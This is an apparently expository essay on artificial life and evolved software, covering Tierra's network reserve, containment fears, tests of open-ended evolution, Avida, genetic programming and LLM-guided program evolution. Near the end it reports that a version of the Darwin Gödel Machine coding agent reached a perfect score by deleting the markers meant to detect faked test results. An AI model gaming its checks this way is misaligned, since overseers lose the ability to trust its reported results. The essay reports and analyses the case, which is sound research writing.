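The new ancestor was a digital version of a multicellular animal. Its "cells" were separate threads of execution that shared one program, much as the cells of a body share one set of genes. According to Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, it had two reproductive cells that copied the program and eight sensory cells that each collected information about a different machine and compared the results. The organism could then send its offspring to the machine with the best conditions.

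Ray's first goal was for the sensory cells to survive natural selection, and his second was for the number of cell types to then increase. He also added an "apocalypse", which killed everything on a machine at random intervals. Programs that never moved would eventually die, so they could not take over the network as they had taken over single computers.

At first the experiment failed. In tests from November 1996 to January 1997, organisms usually lost their sensory cells within a day. Sending offspring to machines at random worked well enough and required much less code. The senses were also faulty, and one bug limited every organism to information about roughly the first fifteen machines on the list, however many were taking part.

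Joseph Hart, Ray's colleague at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto, found and fixed several of these bugs in November 1997. In the next run, the sensory cells survived. In *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, Ray said this was "a thrill" to watch, and Freeman Dyson called the results "tremendously exciting" but said it was hard to assess something so far ahead of its time. The run used sixty machines, all inside ATR, whereas Ray had proposed a worldwide reserve.

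Ray (1998) reported in *Functional Sensory System* that the working senses lasted indefinitely. Organisms without senses had tended to add reproductive cells until they reached the limit of 256, while those with senses kept both their sensory and reproductive tissues at between 4 and 32 cells. In several cases, a gene was present in two copies, one active in each tissue, and the copies gradually diverged. This was encouraging because biologists think gene duplication was important in the evolution of complex animals.

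By 2000 the project had also met the second goal, but only barely. Evolution had split the work of the sensory cells into at least two tasks, done by different groups of cells, which added a third cell type to the two that people had designed. Ray called this the "first indication" that the network could produce the kind of increase he wanted. He counted two cells as different types if they ran different sets of instructions, but warned that some of these differences are trivial and that identifying the ones that matter took a lot of manual work.

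Ray's digital evolution research ended in 2001, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page. He released another version of the software in March 2004, and *Welcome to Tom Ray's publications* lists one more Tierra study, from 2010, among later work mostly on simulated robots and the human mind. The clearest explanation for why the network never grew is in an undated *Interview with Tom Ray*, in which he said he had never organised a public "Tierra@Home" project because he was not convinced a really large network would produce the result he wanted.

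### Scoring the reserve

| Part of the forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of people would run Tierra | About 150 machines took part | Failed |
| A varied network would favour organisms that sense their surroundings | Sensory cells survived once they worked properly | Held |
| The reserve would set off a digital Cambrian explosion | Cell types rose from two to three | Failed |
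| People would domesticate the wild programs and sell them | No such product is known | Failed |

The second verdict is less impressive than it looks, because the network preserved senses that people had designed, and Ray needed the apocalypse to stop organisms from staying where they were. Senses did not evolve from nothing, though Ray had not set out to show that they would.

The third verdict depends on how one reads the proposal. It failed as a forecast about the reserve, because the work ended without anything like an explosion. If it claims only that digital evolution will explode somewhere, some day, it is *too vague to score*. A defender of Ray could also say that nobody has tested the forecast properly, since the reserve had 150 machines instead of thousands. That is a fair point, but Ray, who had more reason than anyone to blame the reserve's size, came to doubt that size was the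 problem.

In 2000 Ray also imagined machines that could understand casual speech and translate between languages, and suggested that evolution might produce intelligent software. By 2026 such machines were in everyday use, so that part of his vision *held by a different route*. Their developers trained neural networks to do well on a numerical score, which is close to the opposite of letting programs evolve freely. As Ray had expected for fuzzy problems, people judge these systems mostly by how they perform, because they cannot check all of their inner workings.

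Ray's doubts deserve credit, although a statement that something might not work can't be scored like a forecast. He was right that digital evolution might not be practical, but the main difficulty turned out to be stagnation rather than slowness. Tierra produced parasites, resistance and cheating very quickly, then stopped producing much that was new. In 2000 he raised a more basic doubt. He wrote that evolution might do great things in living matter but not in computers, like an artist who is brilliant in oil paint but not in stone, though he saw no evidence yet either way.

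### The fear of escape

Ray's original plan was more dangerous than Tierra. According to Levy, he meant to let programs compete in the memory of a real computer, with metal bars over the disk drive and a label reading "containment facility". This was about a year after the Morris worm. If the programs had reached a network, Levy wrote, natural selection would have favoured those hardest to eradicate, much as insects become resistant to DDT. Langton and Farmer suggested using a simulated computer instead, because programs written for it would not run on a real one.

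Ray took the danger seriously, writing in 1991 that evolving programs in real machine code could be difficult to get rid of because they would keep changing. But he added that real machine code might be too brittle to evolve much, which would remove most of the danger. This is a strong objection to the fear of escape, because the programs that did evolve well could run only inside Tierra.

The network version kept this barrier. Ray compared Tierra to an email program, which carries messages from people who are "completely out of control" without doing harm, because the messages are only data. The *Network Tierra FAQ* explains that organisms could not reach a machine that was not running Tierra. If an organism tried to reach an address that was not on the system's list, the system substituted the closest address that was. Sun Microsystems also hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to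 review the project.

Nobody has reported an escape, so Ray's forecast that the organisms would stay inside Tierra *held*, for the reason he gave. The original fear was about programs evolving in real machine code. Ray never released any such programs, so Tierra did not test that fear.

Tierra still caused trouble on real networks by sending too many permitted messages. Ray had foreseen the risk in 1995 and promised hard limits to stop mutants from flooding the network. In early tests, mutations damaged the code that determined when an organism's information was out of date, and some organisms requested new information far too often. In February 1997 the team received a complaint about congestion and went back to testing inside ATR. They removed the instruction that the mutants had overused, but a full-scale test that August overloaded the slower connections between sites, and at some of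 the faster ones Tierra accounted for up to half of all traffic. The team concluded that even the organisms' normal activity was too much for the network.

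## Whether any artificial world has kept producing novelty

Tierra produced parasites, resistant hosts and cheats, but then produced little that was new. Other researchers built worlds with different rules, hoping that evolution in them would keep producing novelty, and a few have reported success. Whether they are right depends heavily on how novelty is tested, and people in the field still disagree about that.

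### What would count

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new kinds of organism or behaviour. Counting anything unfamiliar as new makes the test too easy, because a random number generator keeps printing unfamiliar sequences. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) therefore separates variation, which fits the existing model of a system, from innovation, which requires a change in the model. In Tierra, for example, a program with 81 instructions instead of 80 is a variation. The first parasite was an innovation, because every earlier program that reproduced had used its own copying routine.

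*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) summarises another definition, which requires a system to produce things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. The learning requirement rules out random noise. Both definitions depend on who is observing and what they already know.

According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), some researchers would call a system open-ended only if it produces novelty and its complexity can rise without a limit fixed in advance. This definition requires a measure of complexity that works for any system, which von Neumann already lacked in the 1940s. *TerraLingua* (2026) notes that most definitions make researchers choose beforehand what to track, although an open-ended system should produce things nobody thought to track.

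No experiment can show that novelty will never stop, and Tierra's sudden jumps in program length showed that a quiet period doesn't prove it has stopped. In practice, an experiment can be judged by whether useful novelty kept arriving at an undiminished rate for as long as anyone watched.

### Counting adaptations that last

*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) proposed a numerical test. It assumes that useful innovations tend to persist and harmful ones to disappear, so persistence is evidence of usefulness. The test works as follows:

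1. Researchers choose the components to track, such as genotypes. (A genotype is everything an organism inherits, which for a digital organism is its code.)
2. Each component gets a counter that rises by one for every time step in which the component exists. The count is the component's activity.
3. Diversity is the number of components that exist at a given moment. Mean activity is the sum of their counts divided by the diversity.
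4. New activity covers only components that have just lasted long enough to look useful. It is the sum of the counts that fall within a narrow band, divided by the diversity.

Suppose three genotypes have existed for 10, 40 and 100 steps, and the band runs from 35 to 45. Diversity is 3, mean activity is 50, and new activity is 40 divided by 3, or about 13. New activity excludes the youngest genotype because it may still turn out to be useless, and the oldest because it proved useful long ago.

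Some useless genotypes last a long time by luck. To allow for this, Bedau and his co-authors ran a second simulation, called a "neutral shadow". Whenever an organism was born or died in the first simulation, one was also born or died in the shadow, but the computer chose at random which organism reproduced or died, so being well adapted could not help a genotype persist there. The researchers placed the band around the age at which a genotype was equally likely to come from either simulation, and counted only activity beyond the shadow's.

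They then sorted evolving systems into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All neutral shadows; Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| 2. Bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3. Unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

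In Echo, a world designed by the computer scientist John Holland, agents fight, trade and mate according to strings of letters they inherit. Echo never reached class 3 at any setting Bedau and colleagues tried. For comparison, they used two catalogues of fossils since the Cambrian explosion, one of 7,111 families of all kinds and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. In both, diversity kept rising in the long run despite mass extinctions. They suspected that no existing artificial system was in class 3.

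The comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets genotypes in Echo against whole families of animals and plants. The fossils also had no shadow, because the researchers assumed that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted. They acknowledged that recent rocks are better sampled than old ones, which exaggerates the rise in diversity. The definition of "unbounded" requires growth at least in proportion to time, so a world whose diversity rose forever, but ever more slowly, would count as bounded. A simulation with room for a few thousand organisms also can never hold more than a few thousand genotypes at once.

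Echo's place in class 2 is therefore less of a failure than it sounds. New, well-adapted genotypes kept replacing older ones, in one case over five million time steps. But they were all strings in a format that Holland had fixed, so they were variations rather than innovations. The statistics can't distinguish the two because they cover only the components that someone chose at the start. Bedau and his co-authors called this the "emergence" problem, though they expected a major innovation to affect the counts at other levels.

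Later work changed the test so that a world also counts as unbounded if its mean activity rises without limit while its diversity does not. A simulated world called Geb passed, and its creator then looked for weaknesses in the test and found two. Hash Chemistry, a family of much simpler models, raises similar doubts. Hiroki Sayama has described one version as "a minimalistic open-ended evolutionary system", and *Hash Chemistry* (2026) takes the family further. The program gives each cluster of symbols a fitness that is in effect an arbitrary number. There is always a larger cluster to try, so new types can keep appearing, but a new cluster has no ability that an old one lacked. Geb and Hash Chemistry are the best counterexamples to the claim that no artificial world has passed a test of open-endedness, but they are weak evidence for the forecasts, which were about organisms that do more and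 more.

### Avida and the value of simpler steps

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied how such abilities arise in Avida, a world of digital organisms that resembles Tierra except that programs earn extra processor time by carrying out logic operations on numbers they receive. The researchers rewarded nine operations. The simplest doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU (short for "equals"), multiplied it by 32.

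EQU compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Avida's programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, and needed to use it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could reproduce but could perform none of the nine operations. The populations then evolved for the equivalent of about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

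| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations that got no reward for simpler operations failed to evolve EQU even though they tried more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million in the populations rewarded for every operation. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the ancestor's length, so neither number of attempts is enough to find EQU by blind search.

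In the population that Lenski and his co-authors examined most closely, the first organism to perform EQU came 111 genetic changes after the ancestor. It needed 35 of its 60 instructions for EQU, and 22 of those also served simpler operations. The change just before had cut fitness by more than half, yet when the researchers undid it, EQU disappeared. Evolution could therefore take a harmful step on the way to a complex ability. No particular simpler operation was necessary, because each of the eight was missing from the immediate parent of the first organism to perform EQU in at least one of the 23 successful populations.

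The researchers anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the steps towards EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, since complex features grow out of simpler ones that were already useful. The reply defends Darwin well, but it gives much less support to the expectation that software would grow complex by itself, because a person had written Avida's list of useful steps. Avida's programs survived by out-copying each other, as in natural selection, but the list worked much like a fitness function.

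The experiment shows that copying, mutation and a great many attempts are not enough to produce complexity, but it doesn't prove that a designer has to supply the rewards. Nobody wrote a list of rewards for living things, and in Tierra the programs themselves made new abilities useful, since resistance to parasites is useful only when there are parasites. Anyone who forecasts growing complexity also has to explain what will reward the intermediate steps and what will happen when those rewards run out. Avida rewarded nine abilities, and the most common organism at the end of the closely studied run had all nine.

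### Replicators from random code

The programs in Tierra and Avida all descended from an ancestor that a person wrote. Others have found self-replicators without writing them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) credits John Koza with finding some by random search among Lisp programs. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a computer's memory with random code to see whether replicators would arise and take over.

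The usual soup held 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and most of the rest did nothing. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair into one 128-byte program, ran it, and cut it in half. A program could rewrite both itself and its partner. Nobody scored the programs, and none were added or removed, so a program could multiply only by overwriting others.

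Replicators took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. Few of these replicators can have been present at the start, because only three of another 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 epochs. Takeovers were about as common with mutation switched off. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

The same Google team corrected this two years later. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a way of recognising a replicator directly, without waiting for a takeover, and counted how many programs they had to test before finding one:

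| Method | Programs tested, on average |
|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5 million |
| Drawing random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Drawing random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it makes the start of one 64-byte program easier to line up with the start of the next. So anyone who knows a little about the language can find replicators faster by drawing random programs than by letting programs interact. Interaction is still necessary for a replicator to spread. When Knierim and colleagues stopped the soup from building long strings out of pieces it had already copied, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

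Some soups kept changing after the takeover. In one that used instructions from a real processor, the Z80, the first replicators copied themselves a little at a time and several types coexisted, until replicators that used the processor's block-copy instructions replaced them. In another, written in a version of the language Forth, slightly different replicators were still competing after 20,000 steps. All this novelty arose within the soups, without a model trained on human data. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) finds a close parallel with Barricelli's numbers, which also formed self-copying clusters that nobody had designed.

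But the new abilities were mostly better ways of copying, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues called their evidence of further complexity anecdotal. On a single long tape of Forth code, replicators tended to stay broadly similar, and the shortest hardly changed. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, no replicator appeared in billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, much longer than the first replicators to arise in other languages. Spontaneous replication is real but depends heavily on the language. It shows how copying could begin but doesn't help with Ray's problem of what happens afterwards.

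### Worlds that use models trained on human data

Since 2024 researchers have also used foundation models in artificial life, including large language models and similar systems trained on pictures. They can use these models to judge a world's novelty, choose its direction or write its organisms, and the result means something different in each case.

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scores simulations using CLIP, a model that learned from internet pictures and captions which images people would describe in similar ways. The method compares each picture from a simulation with all earlier ones and finds the closest match. A simulation scores well if even these closest matches are not very similar.

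The researchers used CLIP, an image-recognition model, to score the patterns produced by all 262,144 rules in a family of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that switch on or off according to their neighbours. The scores measured sustained novelty, and Conway's Game of Life, which enthusiasts have studied since 1970 for its unpredictable patterns, came in the top 5%. However, the rules did not evolve during a run, and only the picture kept changing. The researchers did not try the same search in two other kinds of world, Lenia and Boids, because early tests suggested that novelty was hard to sustain there.

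A high novelty score also doesn't indicate whether a world could support life. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) checked the same 262,144 rules for self-replication and found almost no correlation with their novelty scores (−0.002). Many rules that allow replication produce repetitive pictures.

In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model had more influence, because Google's Gemma 3 proposed each new target and the search adjusted the simulation to match it. This can continue for as long as the model keeps proposing new targets, but those targets come largely from what people have written and drawn. The same is true of *TerraLingua*, whose inhabitants are language models that had no assigned goals but were already trained on human text.

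In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, write the organisms. These were programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, the model rewrote programs many times, and the researchers kept those that did best against the winners of earlier rounds.

Selection contributed a great deal. A program that the model wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7% of human-written opponents on average. The researchers also evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. Collectively, the evolved programs could beat or tie with 96% of those opponents, although a typical one managed only 28%. The novelty came from both the model's knowledge of code and selection pressure from the battles, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

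The main experiment had 96 runs, apparently of about 20 rounds each. The programs became better at beating human opponents they had not faced before. But their behaviour changed less from round to round, and programs from different runs came to behave more alike, even though their code stayed just as varied. Part of the slowdown was built into the experiment, because each new opponent was a smaller share of a growing set. The convergence between runs was surprising but weak, and the researchers estimated that it would take an exponential number of rounds to complete. This arms race was slowing down while its programs were still getting better at fighting, although many people had expected an arms race to keep evolution going.

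### The expectations of 2000

In 2000 nine researchers, including Ray, listed fourteen problems they thought the field should solve. Their paper, *Open Problems in Artificial Life* (Bedau, McCaskill et al., 2000), saw potential for "some significant progress on at least the first ten in the next decade". This forecast is too vague to score, because almost any result could count as some progress. Whether the problems have been solved is a clearer test, and *Artificial life: sustainable self-replicating systems* (2021) concluded that none had been. Four of the problems directly concern evolving software.

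| Problem | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2. Show life arising from non-life in a simulated chemistry | Unsolved, though replicators arise from random code |
| 6. Find out what is inevitable in open-ended evolution | Unsolved, with some evidence from repeated runs |
| 11. Show intelligence emerging in an artificial living system | Unsolved; intelligent software arrived by way of training |
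| 12. Evaluate how machines will influence life's next major transition | Unsolved, and hard to test before the transition happens |

*Computational Life* does not meet the list's standard for solving problem 2. According to the list, which predates the paper, replicating programs arising from random machine instructions "would fall short of this goal" unless they also made and maintained their own boundaries and internal organisation. In the usual soup, the simulator sets the boundaries by cutting every program to 64 bytes. The experiments on one long tape had no such boundaries, and the replicators did not build any.

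Problem 6 included the question of whether digital worlds have the same potential for innovation as physical ones. According to the list, many people believed that the digital life of 2000 fell far short. Repeated runs have since shown that some results recur within a single world. In Avida, many different routes lead to EQU, and in Core War, similar fighters evolve. Problem 6, however, is about what all worlds have in common.

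The discussion of problem 12 came closest to an outright prediction. The researchers wrote that many agreed it was "only a matter of time" before artificial life created machines that were alive and intelligent, reproduced, and evolved on their own. This is too vague to score, for the same reason as Butler's 1863 forecast, which used almost the same words.

The field's later assessments have been cautious. In July 2015 researchers met at the University of York to seek a common framework for discussing and evaluating work on open-ended evolution, and they reported progress on several fronts over the preceding decade. "Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models" (2024), which Kenneth Stanley co-wrote, stated that people had identified many necessary conditions for open-endedness but had yet to realise them. It also cited researchers who think open-endedness cannot be measured,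 in which case any forecast of it is too vague to score.

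## Breeding useful software by mutation and selection

In Tierra, programs persisted by out-copying each other, and the system produced little that anyone could use. Other researchers hoped to get working software that nobody had to write. They wrote a fitness function describing what a program should achieve, let a computer vary programs at random, and kept the ones with the best scores.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the boldest version of this forecast in the 1990s. In *Out of Control*, he listed planned projects, including programs with tens of millions of lines of code, and wrote that they needed "a degree of complexity that only evolution can coordinate". That claim *failed*, because programmers later wrote operating systems of that size without breeding them. Kelly also predicted that artificial adaptation would be the central organising force in society in two hundred years,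 which is *not yet due*.

### A learning machine that lost to chance

In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, simulated a very simple computer called Herman on an IBM machine. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958) reported that he did this because, he argued, machines could translate languages or practise a profession only if people either reduced those activities to an exact science or built a machine that could "do things without being told precisely how".

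Herman's programs had 64 instructions. One part of the system, the "learner", produced a program, and another, the "teacher", ran it and checked the answer. A typical task was to read two bits and store a 1 in a particular place only if both bits were 1. After each success, the learner made the instructions in that program more likely to appear in later ones. Herman solved some very simple problems this way, but it took about 1,000 times as long as trying whole programs at random.

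The main problem was that instructions are useful only in combination. An instruction that stores a result is useless unless an earlier one has computed that result, so instructions that had contributed nothing received much of the credit. The teacher also reported only success or failure. A program one step from working was scored the same as one that was nowhere near it, so the search had no information about which changes brought a program closer to working.

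*A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959) reported that grading the instructions improved the machine, but it was still slightly slower than chance. Splitting a problem into parts and solving the easier ones first helped more, much as Avida's programs later needed rewards for simpler operations. Friedberg told the Crimson that the first result had brought him only as close to his goal as the first person to notice paper sticking to a comb was to discovering radio.

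In *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution* (1966), Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh evolved finite-state machines, a kind of program that is easier to vary. These machines read one symbol at a time, predict the next, and move between a small number of internal states. A mutation might add a state or redirect a transition, and the resulting machine always ran. The score counted correct predictions, so it also gave partial credit, but a machine could score well without learning the intended task. When they evolved machines to predict which numbers are prime, the best one eventually always predicted "not prime", which is usually correct because primes become rarer as numbers get larger.

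### Why Lenat's programs worked and then stalled

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM looked for new mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of LISP code. Suppose a function tests whether two lists are identical by stepping through them and comparing their items pair by pair. If a change deletes the comparison but keeps the stepping, the function tests whether the lists are equally long, which is close to the idea of number. Many handwritten rules of thumb, or heuristics, helped AM choose its changes, and other heuristics judged whether the results were interesting.

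AM eventually ran out of useful heuristics for the new subjects it reached. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat described the obvious remedy of letting a program change its heuristics the same way AM changed mathematical concepts. But these changes almost always produced heuristics that were useless or worse. Lenat concluded that AM had benefited from a lucky choice of language. LISP is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to a LISP function often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics, but LISP has no such relationship to heuristics.

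Eurisko, AM's successor, stored each heuristic in dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, so changing one slot usually gave a different but sensible heuristic. Lenat tried the program in eight fields, including the design of three-dimensional computer chips. In 1981 it won a national tournament of the war game Traveller with a fleet it had designed, though the science writer George Johnson noted that Lenat had given it some help. Lenat also let Eurisko rewrite its own control code, but this "always resulted in bugs".

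The explanation is convincing because it accounts for both the success and the failure. It also suggests a limit on the method, since a person had to design a new language before changes in a new field became useful. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, also asked how much of the meaning in such discoveries comes from the choice of representation. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines very close, but that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed.

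### How genetic programming works

Genetic programming became the standard way to breed programs. It extends the genetic algorithm, which John Holland set out in 1975, and John Koza of Stanford did the most to develop and promote it. Poli, Langdon and colleagues (2007) described its purpose as getting computers to solve problems without telling them explicitly how. A run goes as follows:

1. The computer generates a population of random programs.
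2. It runs each one on test inputs and scores the results with a fitness function.
3. It chooses parents, favouring those with good scores.
4. It makes new programs by swapping parts between two parents (crossover) and by changing parts at random (mutation).
5. It returns to step 2, and stops when a program scores well enough.

Suppose we want a formula that gives 1, 3, 7 and 13 when *x* is 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each candidate program can use *x*, whole numbers, addition, subtraction and multiplication. A program's score is its total error over the four inputs, so lower is better.

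| Generation | Program | Outputs | Error | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 14 | Random |
| 1 | x × x | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 10 | Random |
| 1 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 18 | Random |
| 1 | x − 1 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 22 | Random |
| 2 | x + x | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 12 | Mutation: the 1 in x + 1 becomes x |
| 2 | (x × x) + 1 | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 6 | Crossover: x × x replaces the x in x + 1 |
| 2 | x × (x + 1) | 0, 2, 6, 12 | 4 | Crossover: x + 1 replaces an x in x × x |
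| 3 | (x × (x + 1)) + 1 | 1, 3, 7, 13 | 0 | Crossover of the two best programs in generation 2 |

Real runs involve thousands of programs, and many offspring are worse than their parents. The example still shows two improvements on Friedberg's machine. Programs score higher as they get closer to the goal, and crossover moves whole working parts instead of single instructions. Every part is a complete expression, so the offspring always run, which removes one cause of brittleness.

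The example also shows a weakness of the fitness function, which can reward only what it tests. Adding x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to the final program would leave its score perfect, because the extra term is zero for all four test inputs, but the answer at *x* = 4 would be wrong by 24.

### Hillis's sorting networks

Daniel Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 processors, expected evolution to make more complicated things than engineering could. He tested evolution on sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. A network for three numbers can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The list 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3.

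Between 1962 and 1969, people reduced the number of exchanges in the smallest known sorting network for 16 numbers from 65 to 60. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) bred populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. The best network had 65 exchanges. Large groups of similar networks had reached fairly good designs that any small change made worse.

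Hillis then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and its score was the number of lists that a nearby network failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, tests that exposed it multiplied, which kept the networks from settling on a flawed design. Testing also became more efficient because easy tests died out. The best network now had 61 exchanges.

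Hillis's sorting-network experiment is good evidence that a changing fitness function works better than a fixed one, but weaker evidence that evolution surpasses engineers. Hillis started every network with 32 exchanges that most of the best human designs share, so people had supplied about half the solution. He also set the minimum length at 60 exchanges, so evolution could equal the human record but not beat it. Its best network used 61.

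### Koza's forecast

Koza claimed in *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming* (2003) that genetic programming now "routinely" delivered results as good as people's. He counted 36 such results, 14 of which infringed or duplicated inventions patented in the 20th century. His *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010) raised the count to at least 76, including electrical circuits, quantum algorithms and an antenna for a NASA mission.

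A result could qualify in any of eight ways, such as being patentable, matching a result that scientists had once considered an achievement, or holding its own in a competition against people or their programs. Some of these standards are low. One qualifying result was a robot soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 programs written by people. Stronger results include two controllers, devices that keep a machine or process at a desired setting, for which Koza and two colleagues received a US patent. Finding them took nearly 29 days on 1,000 computers.

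Koza's forecast was that growing computing power would produce "an increasing flow" of such results, and more impressive ones. His own group's record was the main evidence:

| Period | Computing power, relative to the first machine | Typical results |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1994 | 1 | Toy problems |
| 1994–1997 | 9 | Two human-competitive results, unrelated to patents |
| 1995–2000 | About 200 | Many 20th-century patents duplicated |
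| 1999–2001 | About 1,400 | Circuits that included their physical layout |
| 2000–2002 | About 14,000 | Six 21st-century patents duplicated |
| 2002, long runs | About 130,000 | Two patentable inventions |

The group also improved its techniques over these years and chose harder problems when it had faster machines, so faster computers don't fully explain the progress. Each step up in the table took roughly ten times as much computing as the last. If computing power doubles every 18 months, as Koza assumed, a tenfold increase takes about five years. He expected an 80-hour run to take 48 minutes within a decade and less than a minute within two.

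Koza's forecast of an increasing flow is *too vague to score* as a claim about random mutation and crossover, because he gave no number. Read more broadly, as a forecast that more computing would let machines produce more and better inventions, it *held by a different route*, because the strongest recent systems do not rely on random changes.

### Why breeding did not replace programmers

Koza's advice on where to use genetic programming helps explain why it stayed specialised. He recommended it where the objective is clear but nobody knows how to program a solution, where a good simulator can score the candidates, where an approximate answer will do, and where small improvements are valuable. Antenna design fits this description very well. Engineers can calculate how well a bent wire transmits, and they don't mind if its shape looks strange.

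Mutation and selection are not suited to producing a payroll program, which must follow hundreds of rules exactly. Being right for 95% of employees is not good enough. Somebody would have to write tests covering every rule, and a programmer who can state the rules that precisely has already done much of the work of writing the program. Evaluating candidate programs also takes a lot of computation. Koza's group used about 10¹⁷ processor cycles for a run that duplicated one recent circuit patent. Random changes make no use of what people already know about programming, so much of this computation goes into testing programs that any programmer would reject at a glance.

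### Ray's guesses about fuzzy tasks and agents

In 1995, Ray guessed that evolution would suit fuzzy problems such as pattern recognition and would produce agents that navigate networks. Both guesses *held by a different route*, because both kinds of software became common but were built with neural networks and gradient training rather than evolution.

Gradient training starts with a network whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. If the error is (*w* − 3)² and the parameter *w* is 1, calculus gives a slope of −4, so raising *w* slightly will reduce the error. Someone mutating *w* would have to test a change to find this out. The difference hardly matters with one parameter, but it matters with a billion, because a single calculation gives the slope for every parameter, while testing a mutated network gives only one score for all the changes together. Gradient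 training therefore solves much of the problem that Friedberg could not solve, which was working out which parts of a program were responsible for its success.

Ray was too quick to rule out breeding software for tasks that require exact answers. A sorting network is correct only if it sorts every list, and evolution came close to the best human design. Breeding needs a reliable test that takes little computation, and exact problems often have better tests than fuzzy ones.

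### Edits proposed by a language model

Since 2023, researchers have revived program breeding by replacing random mutation with a language model. *GAE* (2026) describes the common method, in which the model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator written for the task scores the result, and a selection step keeps the best programs for further changes. The method can still include a looser form of crossover, since the model can be given several earlier programs and combine ideas from them.

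A language model's edits usually produce code that runs. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used a model with downloadable weights to breed rules for what another language model can drop from its working memory. About 100% of the first model's valid edits passed an initial check that the code was grammatical and could load. Random changes to ordinary program code break it far more often. The search can therefore spend its time comparing programs that run, although passing the check doesn't make an edit useful.

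Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was the first of these systems to attract wide attention. It worked on cap sets, which are sets of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch evolved a program that built one with 512. In 2025 Google DeepMind followed it with AlphaEvolve, which combines the Gemini models with automated evaluators and can change much longer programs. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general method, which dated from 1969. It also discovered a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

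The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, applied the method to a coding agent's own code. The agent proposed changes to itself, and the system kept an archive of working versions as possible parents. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. This was an advance over Eurisko, whose attempts to rewrite its control code had only caused bugs. But the language model inside the agent stayed the same, and changing the model turned out to matter more. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly perfect scores in two years.

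Like the earlier evolved machine that always answered "not prime", one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine earned its score without doing anything useful. Zhang and colleagues wanted to reduce cases in which the agent made up the results of tests it had never run, and this version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect made-up results.

More recent systems try to get more out of each evaluation:

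| System, 2026 | What it adds | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | Agents run their own experiments on a program between evaluations | Better programs on two design tasks, with far fewer evaluations |
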